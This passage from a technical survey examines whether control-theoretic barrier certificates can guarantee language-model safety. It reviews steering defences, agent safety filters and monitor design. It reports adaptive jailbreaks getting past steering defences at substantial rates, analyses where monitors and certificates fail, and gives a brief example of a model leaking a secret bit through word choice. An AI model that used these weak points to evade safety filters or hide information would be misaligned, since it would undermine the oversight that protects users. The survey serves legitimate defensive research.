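| Ministral-8B | 51.19 | 23.91 | 0.83 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 19.6 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 19.50 | 8.00 | 0.00 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 53.0 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.06 | 6.88 | 1.28 | 72.0 | 76.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.89 | 5.35 | 0.66 | 62.0 | 63.3 | 24.8 |

Static attacks almost never succeed against BarrierSteer, but adaptive attacks often do. The difference is clearest on Gemma-2-9b, where no static attack succeeded and the adaptive attack succeeded 53 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 23 points across runs. A simpler defence can sometimes work as well. On Llama2-7B, adding a safety reminder to the prompt cut adaptive success to 2.0 per cent, but it raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 41.6 to 68.0 per cent, compared with 43.4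 per cent under BarrierSteer.

Stronger steering increases refusals of harmless prompts and reduces accuracy. On Ministral-8B, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered adaptive success from 19.6 to 11.3 per cent, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 21.0 to 68.3 per cent, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 62.6 to 10.3 per cent. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising α from 0.01 to 1 lowered adaptive success from 24.8 to 2.7 per cent, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 29.4 to 76.9 per cent, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 55.7 to 37.8 per cent. On Gemma-2-9b, no value of α brought adaptive success below 53 per cent.

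Even mild steering can reduce accuracy. Qwen2-1.5B scored 24.9 per cent on GSM8K without a defence and 13.0 per cent with BarrierSteer at α = 0.01. SaP caused a similar drop.

The setting used for some of the main results is also unclear. Tran and colleagues write that they used α = 0.01, but their figures for Ministral, Gemma and Llama match those listed elsewhere for α = 0.1. At α = 0.01, success rates on Ministral were 8.6 per cent for static attacks and 61.3 per cent for the adaptive one, a much weaker result.

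Its differences from SaP help explain BarrierSteer's advantage. SaP bounds the safe region with 30 linear constraints and searches for a nearby safe vector by gradient descent. BarrierSteer allows a curved boundary and computes the correction directly from a formula. On Qwen2-1.5B, BarrierSteer added 2.4 milliseconds of computation per steered token, while SaP added 191. Steering harder with SaP did not close the safety gap. On Gemma-2-9b, SaP's static success rate stayed between 8.0 and 8.5 per cent over a twentyfold range of settings.

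Tran and colleagues also replaced BarrierSteer's own networks with linear ones in a test covering 14 categories of harm. The rate of harmful responses rose from 0.86 to 2.89 per cent, which suggests that curved boundaries help. The unprotected model's rate was 22.77 per cent. The way BarrierSteer computes each correction also matters. When they kept the learned classifier as a trigger but pushed every rejected vector in one fixed way, between 12.5 and 18.2 per cent of static attacks on Gemma-2-9b still succeeded.

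### Following every token through one pass

*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) uses the list (y₁, …, yₖ) of the tokens' hidden vectors at the current layer as the state, with the number of tokens fixed at k. Normalisation keeps each vector on an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. Time in the model is depth through the layers, which the paper approximates by continuous motion. The model includes attention between tokens and the feed-forward networks, so it is far closer to a transformer than dz/dt = u is.

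The controller steers only the first token, which sits in front of the prompt. Safety depends on the last token, because the model uses its final vector to predict the next one. A classifier estimates how toxic the text would be with the predicted token added, and the barrier function is

h(y) = γ − toxicity(yₖ),

where γ is the highest acceptable score.

Steering the first token cannot change h immediately. It moves y₁, which changes how much the last token takes from y₁ through attention, which changes the speed and direction of yₖ. Only then does h begin to respond. A car's accelerator works in a similar way, since it changes the car's speed first and its position later. Control theorists handle this delay with a second function,

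h₁ = (rate of change of h) + a(h),

where a is an increasing function with a(0) = 0. If h starts at or above zero and h₁ stays there, h stays there too. The controller can influence the rate of change of h₁ directly.

Silvestre and colleagues prove that h is a control barrier function of this second-order kind under two conditions. The toxicity score must not be flat near the edge of the safe region or beyond it, and small movements of the first token must be able to push the last token in every direction along its ellipsoid. They show that, at any given state, almost every choice of attention weights meets the second condition. When both conditions hold and a pass starts with h ≥ 0 and h₁ ≥ 0, a suitable controller keeps the toxicity score at or below γ at every depth. They leave the design of that controller to later work and report no experiments.

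### The missing link between passes

This theorem covers one pass through the layers. As Silvestre and colleagues describe it, the model then predicts a token, appends it to the text and starts again from a new initial state. The new state has k + 1 vectors, so it belongs to a different system. The toxicity function also changes, because it includes the text so far as a fixed input.

Let Sₖ be the set that the controller preserves during a pass with k tokens. The theorem applies to the next pass only if that pass starts inside Sₖ₊₁. But the guarantee for Sₖ ends at the top layer of the current pass. Joining the two passes would take a further condition:

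if a pass with k tokens ends in Sₖ, then appending the predicted token gives a starting state in Sₖ₊₁.

This is the step condition for a family of certificates, one for each length, where each step is a whole pass. Silvestre and colleagues do not state or prove such a condition, so their result does not extend by induction from one token to the next.

Even if one pass ends safely, the theorem may not apply to the next. For example, the text "Frankly, the new manager is a complete" contains no insult, so the pass that produced "complete" could have kept its toxicity score below γ throughout. But the likely next word is an insult, so the new pass may start with the toxicity score already rising so fast that h₁ is negative. Steering might still prevent the insult in that case, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

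The method also loses the main benefit of the cache, which is that old entries never change. Every token attends to the first, so if the controller moves the first token along a different path in the next pass, the hidden vectors of all later tokens change too. The software then has to recompute the cache for every new token.

### Adding a safety margin

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, use the same state, clock and controlled token. Their concern is that a controller can satisfy the earlier theorem while h comes arbitrarily close to zero, where a small error could make the output toxic. They require h to stay above a margin ε, using a function that grows without limit as h falls towards ε:

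V(h) = log(h / (h − ε)).

They also choose a target hₜ above the margin. Whenever h is below the target, the controller must lower V towards its value at hₜ, which raises h. Their theorem guarantees that h never falls below its starting value or hₜ, whichever is lower.

The guarantee holds only while the state stays in a region where the first token can influence h₁. This region excludes the neighbourhood of every point where the toxicity score is flat, including the points where toxicity is lowest. The guarantee also requires h to be rising at a set rate from the start if it begins between the margin and the target. Singh and colleagues note that one can check this from the prompt before generation starts, but they do not cover prompts that fail the check.

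They also point out a limit to the earlier result about attention weights. The result holds for "almost every" choice of weights at any one state, but the exceptions can differ from state to state. Because there are infinitely many states, the exceptions taken together could include the weights of a particular trained model. Using the theorem therefore requires checking the condition for that model over the whole region.

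Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits separate layers, finite precision, the causal mask and sampling, and that it assumes the controller acts continuously and with unlimited force. They claim guarantees only for this model and its toxicity score, not for deployed language models.

Singh and colleagues' experiment uses two tokens, each moving on a circle, and a single attention head. The margin was 0.1 and the target 0.3. Over 150 trials, the median closest approach to the toxicity limit was 0.340 with the new filter and 0.080 with the older one. No trial crossed the limit, but 1.3 per cent of trials with the new filter breached the margin. They suspect the cause is that the simulation updates the control at intervals, whereas the theorem assumes continuous updates. The new filter also used about 56 times as much control effort (24.2 compared with 0.43). When they added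 a worst-case disturbance of size 0.1 to the control, 18 per cent of trials with the new filter crossed the limit, compared with 55 per cent with the older one.

A margin could help join one pass to the next if there were a limit on how far h can drop when a new token arrives. With the experiment's settings, a pass that ended at the target of 0.3 could absorb any drop smaller than 0.2, provided the new starting state also met the requirement on its rate of change. But Singh and colleagues derive no such limit, and one seems unlikely to hold in general, because a single word can make a harmless sentence toxic. Their experiment keeps the number of tokens fixed at two.

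### A window of history for agents

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) study language models that take actions, such as driving a simulated car or managing a shopping cart. The state is an encoding of the last H observations and actions, where H can be the model's whole context window. The state is therefore bounded in size, but they do not analyse what happens when relevant information drops out of the window. They count time in steps of the outside world, and separately count tokens while the model writes each action.

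Pandya and colleagues' method, ReGuard, defines failure by outcomes such as a collision or an overspent budget. Like BRT-Align, it learns a value function that measures how close the system will come to failure. Unlike BRT-Align's, this function is defined for an agent that does its best to avoid failure, so a state counts as safe if some sequence of actions can keep it safe. If the values were exact, these states would form the largest set in which the agent can remain without failing. The researchers train a network to approximate the values and state that their method has no formal guarantee.

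In the driving test, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs. A controller with direct access to the car's physical state did so in 85.2 per cent, and GPT-4o, which had no training for the task, did so in 31.7 per cent. ReGuard identified only 56 per cent of the actions after which its recovery plan would fail, and wrongly treated the rest as recoverable. In the shopping test, ReGuard and GPT-4o each kept seven of eight carts within budget.

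The driving task suits a fixed-size state unusually well. Three numbers describe the car's position and heading, and the obstacles do not move. Each observation includes these numbers and the car's distances from the obstacles and road edges, so the latest observation contains what the controller needs and earlier ones add little. In a long conversation, by contrast, a detail from the first message can determine whether the latest answer is harmful.

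### Their value as defences

These methods can be useful without a proof. One hidden vector is not the model's full state, but it can carry enough information about a response to predict harm several tokens ahead. BarrierSteer shows that control theory can improve a defence even where the theorem behind it does not apply. The method needs no change to the model's weights, adds little time, and made adaptive attacks less successful on all four models tested.

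A single successful attack refutes a certificate. BarrierSteer let through about one in five adaptive attacks on Ministral-8B and about half of those on Gemma-2-9b. Tran and colleagues present it as one layer of defence and say it is not yet ready for production.

| Work | State | Clock | What the authors prove | What they leave out | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnik and Bansal | One layer-20 hidden vector | Tokens | No invariance theorem | The rest of the cache; sampling | Flagged 98.5% of offensive and 25.0% of inoffensive responses (Llama2-7b) |
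| Tran and colleagues | One layer-20 hidden vector | Tokens | Local invariance for dz/dt = u | The rest of the cache; the transformer's own dynamics | Adaptive attack success fell from 74% to 19.6% (Ministral-8B) |
| Silvestre and colleagues | k hidden vectors | Depth | A safe control exists within one pass, under conditions | The link to the next pass; separate layers | No experiments |
| Singh and colleagues | k hidden vectors | Depth | A safety margin within one pass, inside a restricted region | The link to the next pass; separate layers, causal mask and sampling | 1.3% of trials breached the margin (two-token model) |
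| Pandya and colleagues | Encoding of the last H observations and actions | Steps in the world | No guarantee for the trained network | Anything older than the window | 77.3% of simulated drives succeeded |

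## What must a fixed-size state contain for its invariant set to mean anything?

A fixed-size state must contain enough information to determine its own next value, to tell safe histories from unsafe ones, and to limit which tokens can come next. An invariant set of such states then gives an invariant set of full histories, at every length. Otherwise, the model can still produce unsafe text even if the proof about the fixed-size state is correct.

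### A test in three parts

Let s be a history, meaning all the tokens so far, and let sw be the same history with the token w added. A map σ reduces each history to a state z = σ(s), which might be a running total, the last few words or a single hidden vector. The test has three parts:

- Update: z and the new token determine the next z. In symbols, there is one function F such that σ(sw) = F(σ(s), w) for every history s and token w.
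- Safety: z determines whether s is safe. There is a set U of states that contains σ(s) whenever s is unsafe. Ideally U contains nothing else, but a larger U only causes false alarms.
- Next tokens: z determines which tokens can follow s, or at least a set A(z) that leaves none of them out.

Suppose a set C of states contains the state of every starting history, shares no state with U, and satisfies the step condition: if z is in C and w is in A(z), then F(z, w) is in C. Let C* be the set of histories whose state is in C.

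Let s be any history in C* and w any token that can follow it. The next-tokens part guarantees that w is in A(σ(s)). The update part guarantees that the state of sw is F(σ(s), w), which is in C by the step condition. So sw is in C*. Every starting history is in C*, so by induction every history the model can produce from there is too. None of these histories is unsafe, because the safety part guarantees that an unsafe history's state is in U, which is disjoint from C.

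If B is a barrier certificate for z, then B(σ(s)) is a barrier certificate for histories s. This formula applies to histories of every length, as a growing cache requires. The proof also works if s is the cache instead of the text and the cache update φ(s, w) replaces sw.

Control engineers use the same construction for complicated systems. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) designs a safety controller for a simpler system and transfers it to the original through a map between their states. The original system's safe set then consists of the states that the map sends into the simpler system's safe set.

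The three parts also resemble the definition of an information state in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024), which is used for decision-makers who see only part of their environment. An information state updates recursively and is sufficient to predict the expected reward and the probabilities of the next observation. For a barrier certificate, the state only has to determine which tokens are possible, because the certificate covers every continuation, however unlikely. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) makes the corresponding change in control theory, replacing the probabilities with the set of observations that could come next.

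### When two histories share a state

Suppose a software agent can take three actions: R reads a private file, S sends a message, and P does something harmless. The agent must never send a message after reading a private file. An engineer chooses the latest action as the state.

The histories PP and RP are both safe and have the same state, P. If the agent then sends a message, the histories become PPS, which is safe, and RPS, which is not. The update part of the test holds, since the next state is always the new action. The safety part fails, because S is the state of both a safe history and an unsafe one.

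An engineer who had seen only sessions without private files might label all three states safe. The whole state space would then be an invariant set containing no state labeled unsafe. That claim is well-posed but useless, because the agent can still read a private file and send its contents.

Taking the worst case over histories that share a state repairs the proof. A state counts as unsafe if any history that maps to it is unsafe. If z and w leave several possible next states, F returns all of them, and the step condition must hold for each. A(z) includes every token that can follow any history that maps to z. The induction then works as before. *Abstractions for Symbolic Controller Synthesis are Composable* (2018) describes such abstractions as conservative because they allow more outcomes than the real system has, so a controller that works for the abstraction also works for the system.

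However, the certificate may rule out harmless behaviour. In the example, S becomes an unsafe state, so a filter must block every message, even in sessions where the agent has read nothing. Without a filter, if S can follow any action, every state can lead to an unsafe one, so no non-empty invariant set remains.

One bit of state is enough to enforce a rule against sending after a file read. The monitor for this rule in Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and stops the program only if it tries to send from the second. But the bit can still be too coarse to determine which tokens may come next. Suppose an agent sometimes sends after reading a file, but never when its instructions forbid it. The bit doesn't record the instructions, so A(z) must include S, and a certificate for the unfiltered agent fails even in sessions where the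 agent would not have sent. A filter avoids this problem because it decides which actions get through, so A(z) is the set it permits.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents...* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) builds such a filter for language-model agents that use software tools. The paper reduces the unbounded transcript to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files or has already made an irreversible call. Its main assumption, a probabilistic version of the update part, is that once these facts and the next tool call are given, the rest of the transcript does not change the odds of what happens next.

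They also calculate how much the risk bound grows if this is only roughly true. Suppose that, for any two histories with the same facts, the absolute differences between their next-state probabilities sum to at most η. Taking the worst case over those histories then raises the certified risk by at most Tη/2 over T calls. Even a small η can therefore make the certificate useless for a long task. With η = 0.01 and 50 calls, the bound could rise by 0.25, which is far too much if the action is deleting a company's database.

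A filter can always meet the risk limit by making the agent hand every task to a human at the first step. Baheri and Wei call that filter "safe and useless" and search for one that forbids less. In their experiments, seven agents, six of them based on open-weights models, produced no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes under a filter built from logs. The method suits this setting because software can record the harm as an event, such as a deletion, whereas offensive text is harder to reduce to a list of facts.

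### Safety rules as forbidden prefixes

The information the state must record depends on the rule. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, call a finite sequence a bad prefix if every infinite continuation of it breaks the rule. A rule is a safety property if every infinite sequence that breaks it has a bad prefix. Each violation therefore happens at a definite point, and nothing the model writes later can undo it.

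A ban on a phrase is a safety property. So is "the model answers within 500 tokens", because a violation is complete at token 500. "The model eventually answers the question" is not a safety property, because any unfinished text could still continue with an answer.

This definition excludes some rules that matter for language models. Schneider points out that one execution is not enough to judge information flow, because it depends on what else the program might have done. For example, a model could reveal the first bit of a password by ending its reply with "thanks" if the bit is 1 and "cheers" if it is 0. Neither reply is a violation by itself. A certificate over single histories can express a rule against repeating the password, but it cannot directly express a rule against leaking it.

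For a safety property, a monitor can read the text token by token and enter an alarm state when it reaches a bad prefix. Kupferman and Vardi combine the monitor with the system and then check that the combination never reaches the alarm state, which is the kind of claim a barrier certificate proves. The monitor's state is enough for the update and safety parts of the test, but the next-tokens part still depends on the language model or on a filter.

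Two histories are equivalent if every continuation gets the same verdict after both. In 1957 John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved that a monitor with finitely many states exists exactly when this relation divides the histories into finitely many classes. The smallest such monitor has one state per class. The theorem means that a finite monitor exists exactly when the bad prefixes form a regular language, which is a set of strings that a finite-state machine can recognise.

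If two histories are inequivalent, some continuation is allowed after one and forbidden after the other. A monitor that puts both histories in the same state processes that continuation identically in both cases, so one of its verdicts is wrong. Conversely, the equivalence classes can serve as states, because adding the same token to two equivalent histories gives two equivalent histories. *ResidualAuth* (2026) gives a version of this proof for language agents whose permissions a user can later revoke.

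*Global Coherence* (2026) gives engineers a criterion for what to store. A fact belongs in the state exactly when forgetting it would merge histories with different valid futures. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) uses the Myhill-Nerode theorem to test trained models. It samples pairs of sequences that lead to the same true state and pairs that lead to different ones, then measures whether the model treats the first kind as equivalent and distinguishes the second. Sampling can find pairs that the model wrongly merges, but it cannot prove that none exist.

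### Three rules and the states they need

Suppose the banned phrase is "red red blue", with each word one token. The monitor only has to track how much of the phrase the latest words match, which gives four states, from 0 (nothing) to 3 (the whole phrase). After "red red red" it stays in state 2, because the last two words still match the beginning of the phrase. A phrase of m tokens needs m + 1 states, however long the conversation gets. If every token can always come next, as in ordinary sampling, three more tokens can complete the phrase from any state, so no safe set is invariant. But a filter that removes "blue" in state 2 makes the set {0, 1, 2} invariant, and the model can still write almost anything else.

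Suppose a user gives the model a k-bit secret that the model must never repeat. If two histories contain different secrets, writing out the first secret breaks the rule in only one of them. A monitor therefore needs a different state for each of the 2ᵏ possible secrets, which is about a million states for a 20-bit secret and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for a 128-bit encryption key. If the secret can have any length, no finite number of states is enough.

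If the state drops the secret, any k-bit string might be the secret, so the filter has to block them all. As a compromise, the monitor could store an h-bit fingerprint of the secret, computed by a fixed function that spreads the k-bit strings evenly over the fingerprints, and block every string with the same fingerprint. This is sound because the secret always matches its own fingerprint, but it also blocks one in 2ʰ harmless strings, or about one in a million if h is 20. The designer can choose how many harmless strings to block in exchange for a smaller state.

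A spending limit needs a smaller state. If an agent may spend at most $100, in whole dollars, the state z is the total spent so far. Totals of $60 and $61 belong to different classes because a $40 purchase is allowed after $60 but not after $61. There are 101 permitted totals, plus one state for having overspent. The certificate is B(z) = z − 100, and a filter that rejects any purchase above the remaining budget makes the set B ≤ 0 invariant. The state stays the same size however many purchases or enquiries the agent makes.

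A state can also need much less storage than its number of possible values suggests. *Global Coherence* studies a monitor that tracks a budget of B units and k obligations, each either open or met, using (B + 1)2ᵏ + 2 states. With a budget of 100 and ten obligations, that is 103,426 states, but 17 bits are enough to store the budget and the obligations. Listing every state becomes difficult as k grows, but a method that reasons about the budget and each obligation separately may avoid this problem.

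A certificate can exist even when there are infinitely many cases. If the user can keep adding money to the agent's budget, the balance has no upper limit and no finite monitor exists, but one integer is enough to track it, and B = −balance is a certificate. Ferrère, Henzinger and Saraç study monitors with integer registers for rules like this budget limit in *A Theory of Register Monitors* (2018). One of their examples is a server that may never grant more requests than it has received.

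These rules are easy because a program can read the relevant events directly from the text. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes TemporalGuard, a tool that translates the messages of a conversation into true-or-false statements and then checks rules about past statements. The check is exact, but the translation is not always exact. If a classifier decides whether a message is offensive, the guarantee applies only to the classifier's labels, so an offensive message that it misclassifies can pass.

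### Why the number of coordinates is the wrong measure

It is tempting to think that a growing history cannot fit into a fixed number of coordinates. In exact arithmetic, it fits into one. Number the tokens from 1 to V, start with x = 0, and update x with each new token w:

x' = (w + x)/(V + 1).

With V = 2, the history (1, 2) takes x from 0 to 1/3 and then to (2 + 1/3)/3 = 7/9. The history (2, 1) takes it to 2/3 and then to (1 + 2/3)/3 = 5/9. In base 3, these final values are 0.21 and 0.12, whose digits are the tokens from newest to oldest. No token is numbered 0, so histories of different lengths also get different values. Repeatedly multiplying x by 3 and removing the whole part recovers the tokens, since each whole part is one token.

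x therefore passes all three parts of the test for any model and any rule. Its update is simple, and because it determines the entire history, it determines whether that history is safe and which tokens can follow. The converse that Murali and colleagues proved then guarantees that every safe model has a certificate that is a function of this single number, though that certificate is no easier to write down than before.

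Computer scientists have long used encodings of this kind. *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages* (2020) describes one from Siegelmann and Sontag in which a single number v stores a stack of zeros and ones, and adding the symbol I changes v to v/4 + I/2 + 1/4. Ferrère and colleagues prove that six integer registers, with addition and equality tests, can monitor every computable safety property. We can therefore learn almost nothing about how hard a rule is by counting coordinates.

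The trick fails on real hardware because precision is finite. A state of d numbers with b bits each can take at most 2ᵇᵈ values, so by the Myhill–Nerode theorem it can monitor only regular languages exactly. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes the same limit for recurrent neural networks, which recognise only regular languages with finite precision and a fixed amount of computation per symbol, but can carry out any computation with unlimited precision and time.

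A standard 64-bit floating-point number keeps 53 significant bits. With GPT-2 small's vocabulary, each token takes up about 15.6 bits, so x has room for three tokens. The newest token occupies the leading bits, so rounding erases the oldest tokens first, and a secret from the start of the conversation would be gone by the fourth token.

More precision would not give engineers a certificate they could check. With V = 2, two histories of 20 tokens that differ only in the first token have numbers that differ by 3⁻²⁰, or about 0.0000000003. If that token decides whether the latest message is safe, B must be at most zero at one point and positive at the other. For B to rise by even 0.1 over that distance, its Lipschitz constant must be at least 350 million. With GPT-2's vocabulary, histories of only ten tokens require a constant of about 10⁴⁶. No single constant works for every length, and no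 continuous B on the interval from 0 to 1 can keep a fixed margin between the safe and unsafe histories of all lengths. The spending certificate z − 100 also depends on one number, but its Lipschitz constant is 1.

The update shrinks any difference in x by a factor of V + 1 at each step, so it is very smooth and is not the source of the trouble. But the same shrinking leaves old information in differences too small to use.

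In the encoding above, a single 2 gives 2/3, and ten 2s followed by a 1 give a number only 0.000006 smaller, so even the newest token can be hard to read. Leaving some digits unused helps a little. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) uses base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3, which leaves gaps that let continuous functions tell the leading digits apart. But the gaps shrink fourfold with each step back, so old tokens remain hard to read.

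One could instead let the number grow. A monitor in Ferrère and colleagues' paper stores a binary key by changing x to 2x or 2x + 1 for each bit, and stores the key's length in another register. Different keys of the same length give values of x at least 1 apart, so a steep barrier is unnecessary. But x has no upper limit, so the finite check fails, as it does when it must cover caches of every length.

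Real transformers also seem to encode whole histories in fixed-length vectors. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that the last token's final hidden vector is almost surely different for every text up to the context limit, given exact arithmetic and standard assumptions about initialisation and training. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models. One hidden vector can therefore pass the three-part test mathematically, which might appear to justify the single-vector methods.

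Vectors can differ without being usefully far apart, though. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm for recovering the text needs the hidden vectors at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work. Their theorem also doesn't cover rounding to a limited set of values. GPT-2 small's last vector has 768 numbers, which hold 12,288 bits in 16-bit arithmetic, but identifying one text of 1,024 tokens takes about 15,992 bits. From 787 tokens onwards, there are more possible texts than possible vectors, so some texts must share a vector.

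## Does truncating the context restore a usable invariant set?

Truncating the context gives a language model a finite set of states, but not a usable invariant set under ordinary sampling. Any set that the model cannot leave contains every text that fills the context window, including the unsafe ones. Forbidding certain tokens fixes this, and a weaker certificate can bound the probability of harm over a fixed number of tokens. Neither works for a rule that depends on text the system has already deleted.

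### A finite set of windows

A system that truncates keeps at most the last T tokens of the text, known as the window. With T = 3, adding "down" to the window "the cat sat" gives "cat sat down".

The model must recompute its cache after each deletion. In GPT-2 small, every remaining token has moved one place closer to the start, so it gets a different position vector. Its old keys and values may also carry information from the deleted token, which it attended to earlier. Recomputing everything from the window removes that information, so the cache depends on the window alone. (Systems that drop old cache entries without recomputing behave differently.)

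Generation then becomes the Markov chain mentioned earlier, in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. Pakniyat shows that the chain is time-homogeneous, meaning that its transition probabilities are the same at every step. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) had already derived such a chain for models of any architecture that compute next-token probabilities from a limited window.

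All four premises of the barrier argument now hold. The check is finite because there are finitely many windows. With a vocabulary of V = 50,257 tokens and T = 1,024, GPT-2 small has 50,257¹⁰²⁴ full windows, or roughly 10⁴⁸¹⁴. That is too many to check one by one, so a certificate still needs an argument that covers many windows at once.

Most of these windows are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates that on the order of V × bᵀ⁻¹ windows are linguistically valid, where b is the number of tokens that can sensibly come next. Even if b were only 10, GPT-2 small would have about 5 × 10¹⁰²⁷ valid windows. These don't form an invariant set either, because one odd token takes the model out of the set.

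### Every full window is reachable

Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so sampling from its output can produce any token. This holds at any positive temperature, the number by which the sampler divides the logits to control how varied its choices are.

From any starting text, the sampler can reach any full window of T tokens in T steps by drawing that window's tokens in order, since each has a positive probability. By the last step, the new tokens have replaced all the old text. With T = 3, for example, the window aaa can become aab, then aba, then bab. Zekri and colleagues use this fact to prove that the full windows form a single recurrent class, a set of states that the chain never leaves and in which it can get from any state to any other.

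Suppose C is a non-empty invariant set. From any text in C, the model can reach every full window, and it cannot leave C, so C contains every full window. If even one of the 10⁴⁸¹⁴ full windows is unsafe, then no non-empty invariant set is safe. For the certificate, this means that if B ≤ 0 at one prompt and the step condition holds, then B ≤ 0 at every full window, including the unsafe one, which contradicts the unsafe condition.

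Rounding creates a few exceptions. In 32-bit arithmetic, a token's probability rounds to zero when its logit, after division by the temperature, is more than about 100 below the highest. At a temperature of 0.2, this is a gap of about 20 between the original logits. But a certificate could use these zeros only if someone established where they occur for every window in the set.

A window that the model can reach may still be very unlikely to appear. Zekri and colleagues trained a small GPT-style model with a vocabulary of two tokens and windows of up to three tokens, which gives it 14 states. The chain took 300 steps to settle into its long-run frequencies at temperature 1 and 30 steps at temperature 2. At temperature 0.2, it had not settled after a million steps. GPT-2 small has 10⁴⁸¹⁴ full windows, and the probabilities of reaching each one in 1,024 steps add up to 1, so some windows may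 take extremely long to appear. An unsafe set is usually much easier to reach than a single window, though, because it can contain many windows, such as every window with a certain phrase.

### A two-token example

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, a and b, the window holds three tokens, and the model must never write bbb. At each step it writes b with probability 0.01, whatever the window contains. The window starts as aaa.

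The search for an invariant set starts with the seven safe windows and repeatedly removes any window from which the next token can lead outside the set. The first round removes abb, because another b would make bbb. The second removes aab and bab, which can lead to abb. The third removes the remaining windows, aaa, aba, baa and bba, which can lead to aab or bab, so the set is empty.

Yet the model is quite safe over short texts. The probability that three given tokens are all b is 0.01³, or one in a million, and 1,000 tokens contain 998 runs of three, so the risk of writing bbb within 1,000 tokens is at most 0.0998 per cent. The risk grows to about 63 per cent after a million tokens and 99.995 per cent after ten million. On average, the model takes 1,010,100 tokens to write its first bbb.

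The same thing happens in general. *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes* (Tkachev and Abate, 2012) calls a set absorbing if the process stays in it with probability 1. It proves, for a broad class of processes that includes every finite Markov chain, that if a safe set contains no absorbing subset, the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every starting state. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) similarly proves that, for continuous systems whose disturbances have full support on a bounded set, a safe set contains a subset that is invariant under every disturbance if and only if at least one starting state has a positive probability of staying safe forever. In these systems, when no invariant set exists, a designer therefore cannot rely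 on the system probably staying safe forever.

A guarantee that a process will stay in a safe set forever can fail if the process has even a tiny chance of leaving at each step. Tkachev and Abate start with a process that can stay in a set forever, then change it so that, with a small probability δ at each step, it jumps to a random state that may lie outside the set. This changes the one-step behaviour by at most 2δ, but the probability of staying in the set forever falls to zero from every starting state, however small δ is. An analyst who ignores tokens with a combined probability of one in a billion at each step therefore misjudges the safety probability by at most one in a million over 1,000 tokens, but the error could be as large as 1 over unlimited time.

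### Letting the text end

Real models can emit an end-of-text token, after which generation stops. A finished text never changes, so the safe finished texts form a non-trivial invariant set, but this set doesn't contain the prompt. While the model is still generating, it can reach bbb from every window, so an ordinary barrier certificate that starts from the prompt still fails.

The long-run probability changes a great deal, however. Suppose that the toy model ends its text with probability 0.001 at each step, chooses b with probability 0.01 as before, and otherwise chooses a. Let h be the probability that it ever writes bbb, starting from a window that ends in a. Working through windows that end in one or two b's gives

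h = 0.989 × (1 + 0.01 + 0.01²) × h + 0.01³,

so h is about 0.00099. The risk over unlimited time is about 0.1 per cent, instead of certainty. Wu and colleagues split their problem in a similar way. They first find an invariant set and then bound the probability that the system reaches it in a fixed number of steps without becoming unsafe on the way.

Text generated by full-support sampling is almost certain to end. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues show in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) that if a model's hidden vectors are bounded, as normalisation ensures, the end token's probability never falls below some constant ξ > 0. The probability that the text is still going after t tokens is then at most (1 − ξ)ᵗ, which shrinks to zero. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) proves that the text is still almost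 certain to end if the end token's probability shrinks as the text grows, provided that it stays above the terms of a series with an infinite sum, such as 1/n.

In a conversation, though, the end token only finishes a reply, and generation resumes when the user writes another message. If the toy model starts each reply from aaa, its risk over 1,000 replies is about 63 per cent. A time limit on the whole conversation would make the stopping state permanent again.

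### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Most deployed samplers choose from only part of the vocabulary. Top-k sampling chooses among the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling chooses among the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability exceeds p. Both can invalidate the reachability argument. With top-p sampling at p = 0.9, the original toy model always chooses a, because a alone has probability 0.99, so all seven safe windows form an invariant set.

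This is easy in the toy model because b is unlikely in every window. In a real model, the tokens that remain after the cut-off depend on the window, and an unsafe token may be among the most likely. A designer would have to show that, for every window in the proposed set, none of the remaining tokens leads out of the set.

The cut-off can also remove the end token. Welleck and colleagues construct a model that would stop with probability 1 under full-support sampling but runs forever under any method that always leaves out the least likely token, because the end token always ranks last. They fix this by keeping the end token available at every step. For safety, this means the model can still reach finished text, which is the only invariant set in the earlier example.

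*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses a cut-off to make exact checking possible for short texts. Its tool, LLMCHECKER, starts from one prompt and at each step follows just enough of the most likely tokens to reach a chosen number or combined probability. It builds a Markov chain of the resulting texts up to a maximum length and computes the probability that, for example, a text becomes biased. For Google's Gemma, three tokens were enough on average to cover 90 per cent of the probability.

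Three choices at each of 20 steps give about 3.5 billion texts. LLMCHECKER sends the probability of the tokens it drops to a terminal state. If the retained tokens held exactly 90 per cent of the probability at each step, the chain would describe only about 12 per cent of the unrestricted model's behaviour after 20 tokens. The method therefore gives exact answers about a restricted sampler on one prompt, but it doesn't produce an invariant set for the unrestricted model.

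### Forbidding tokens deliberately
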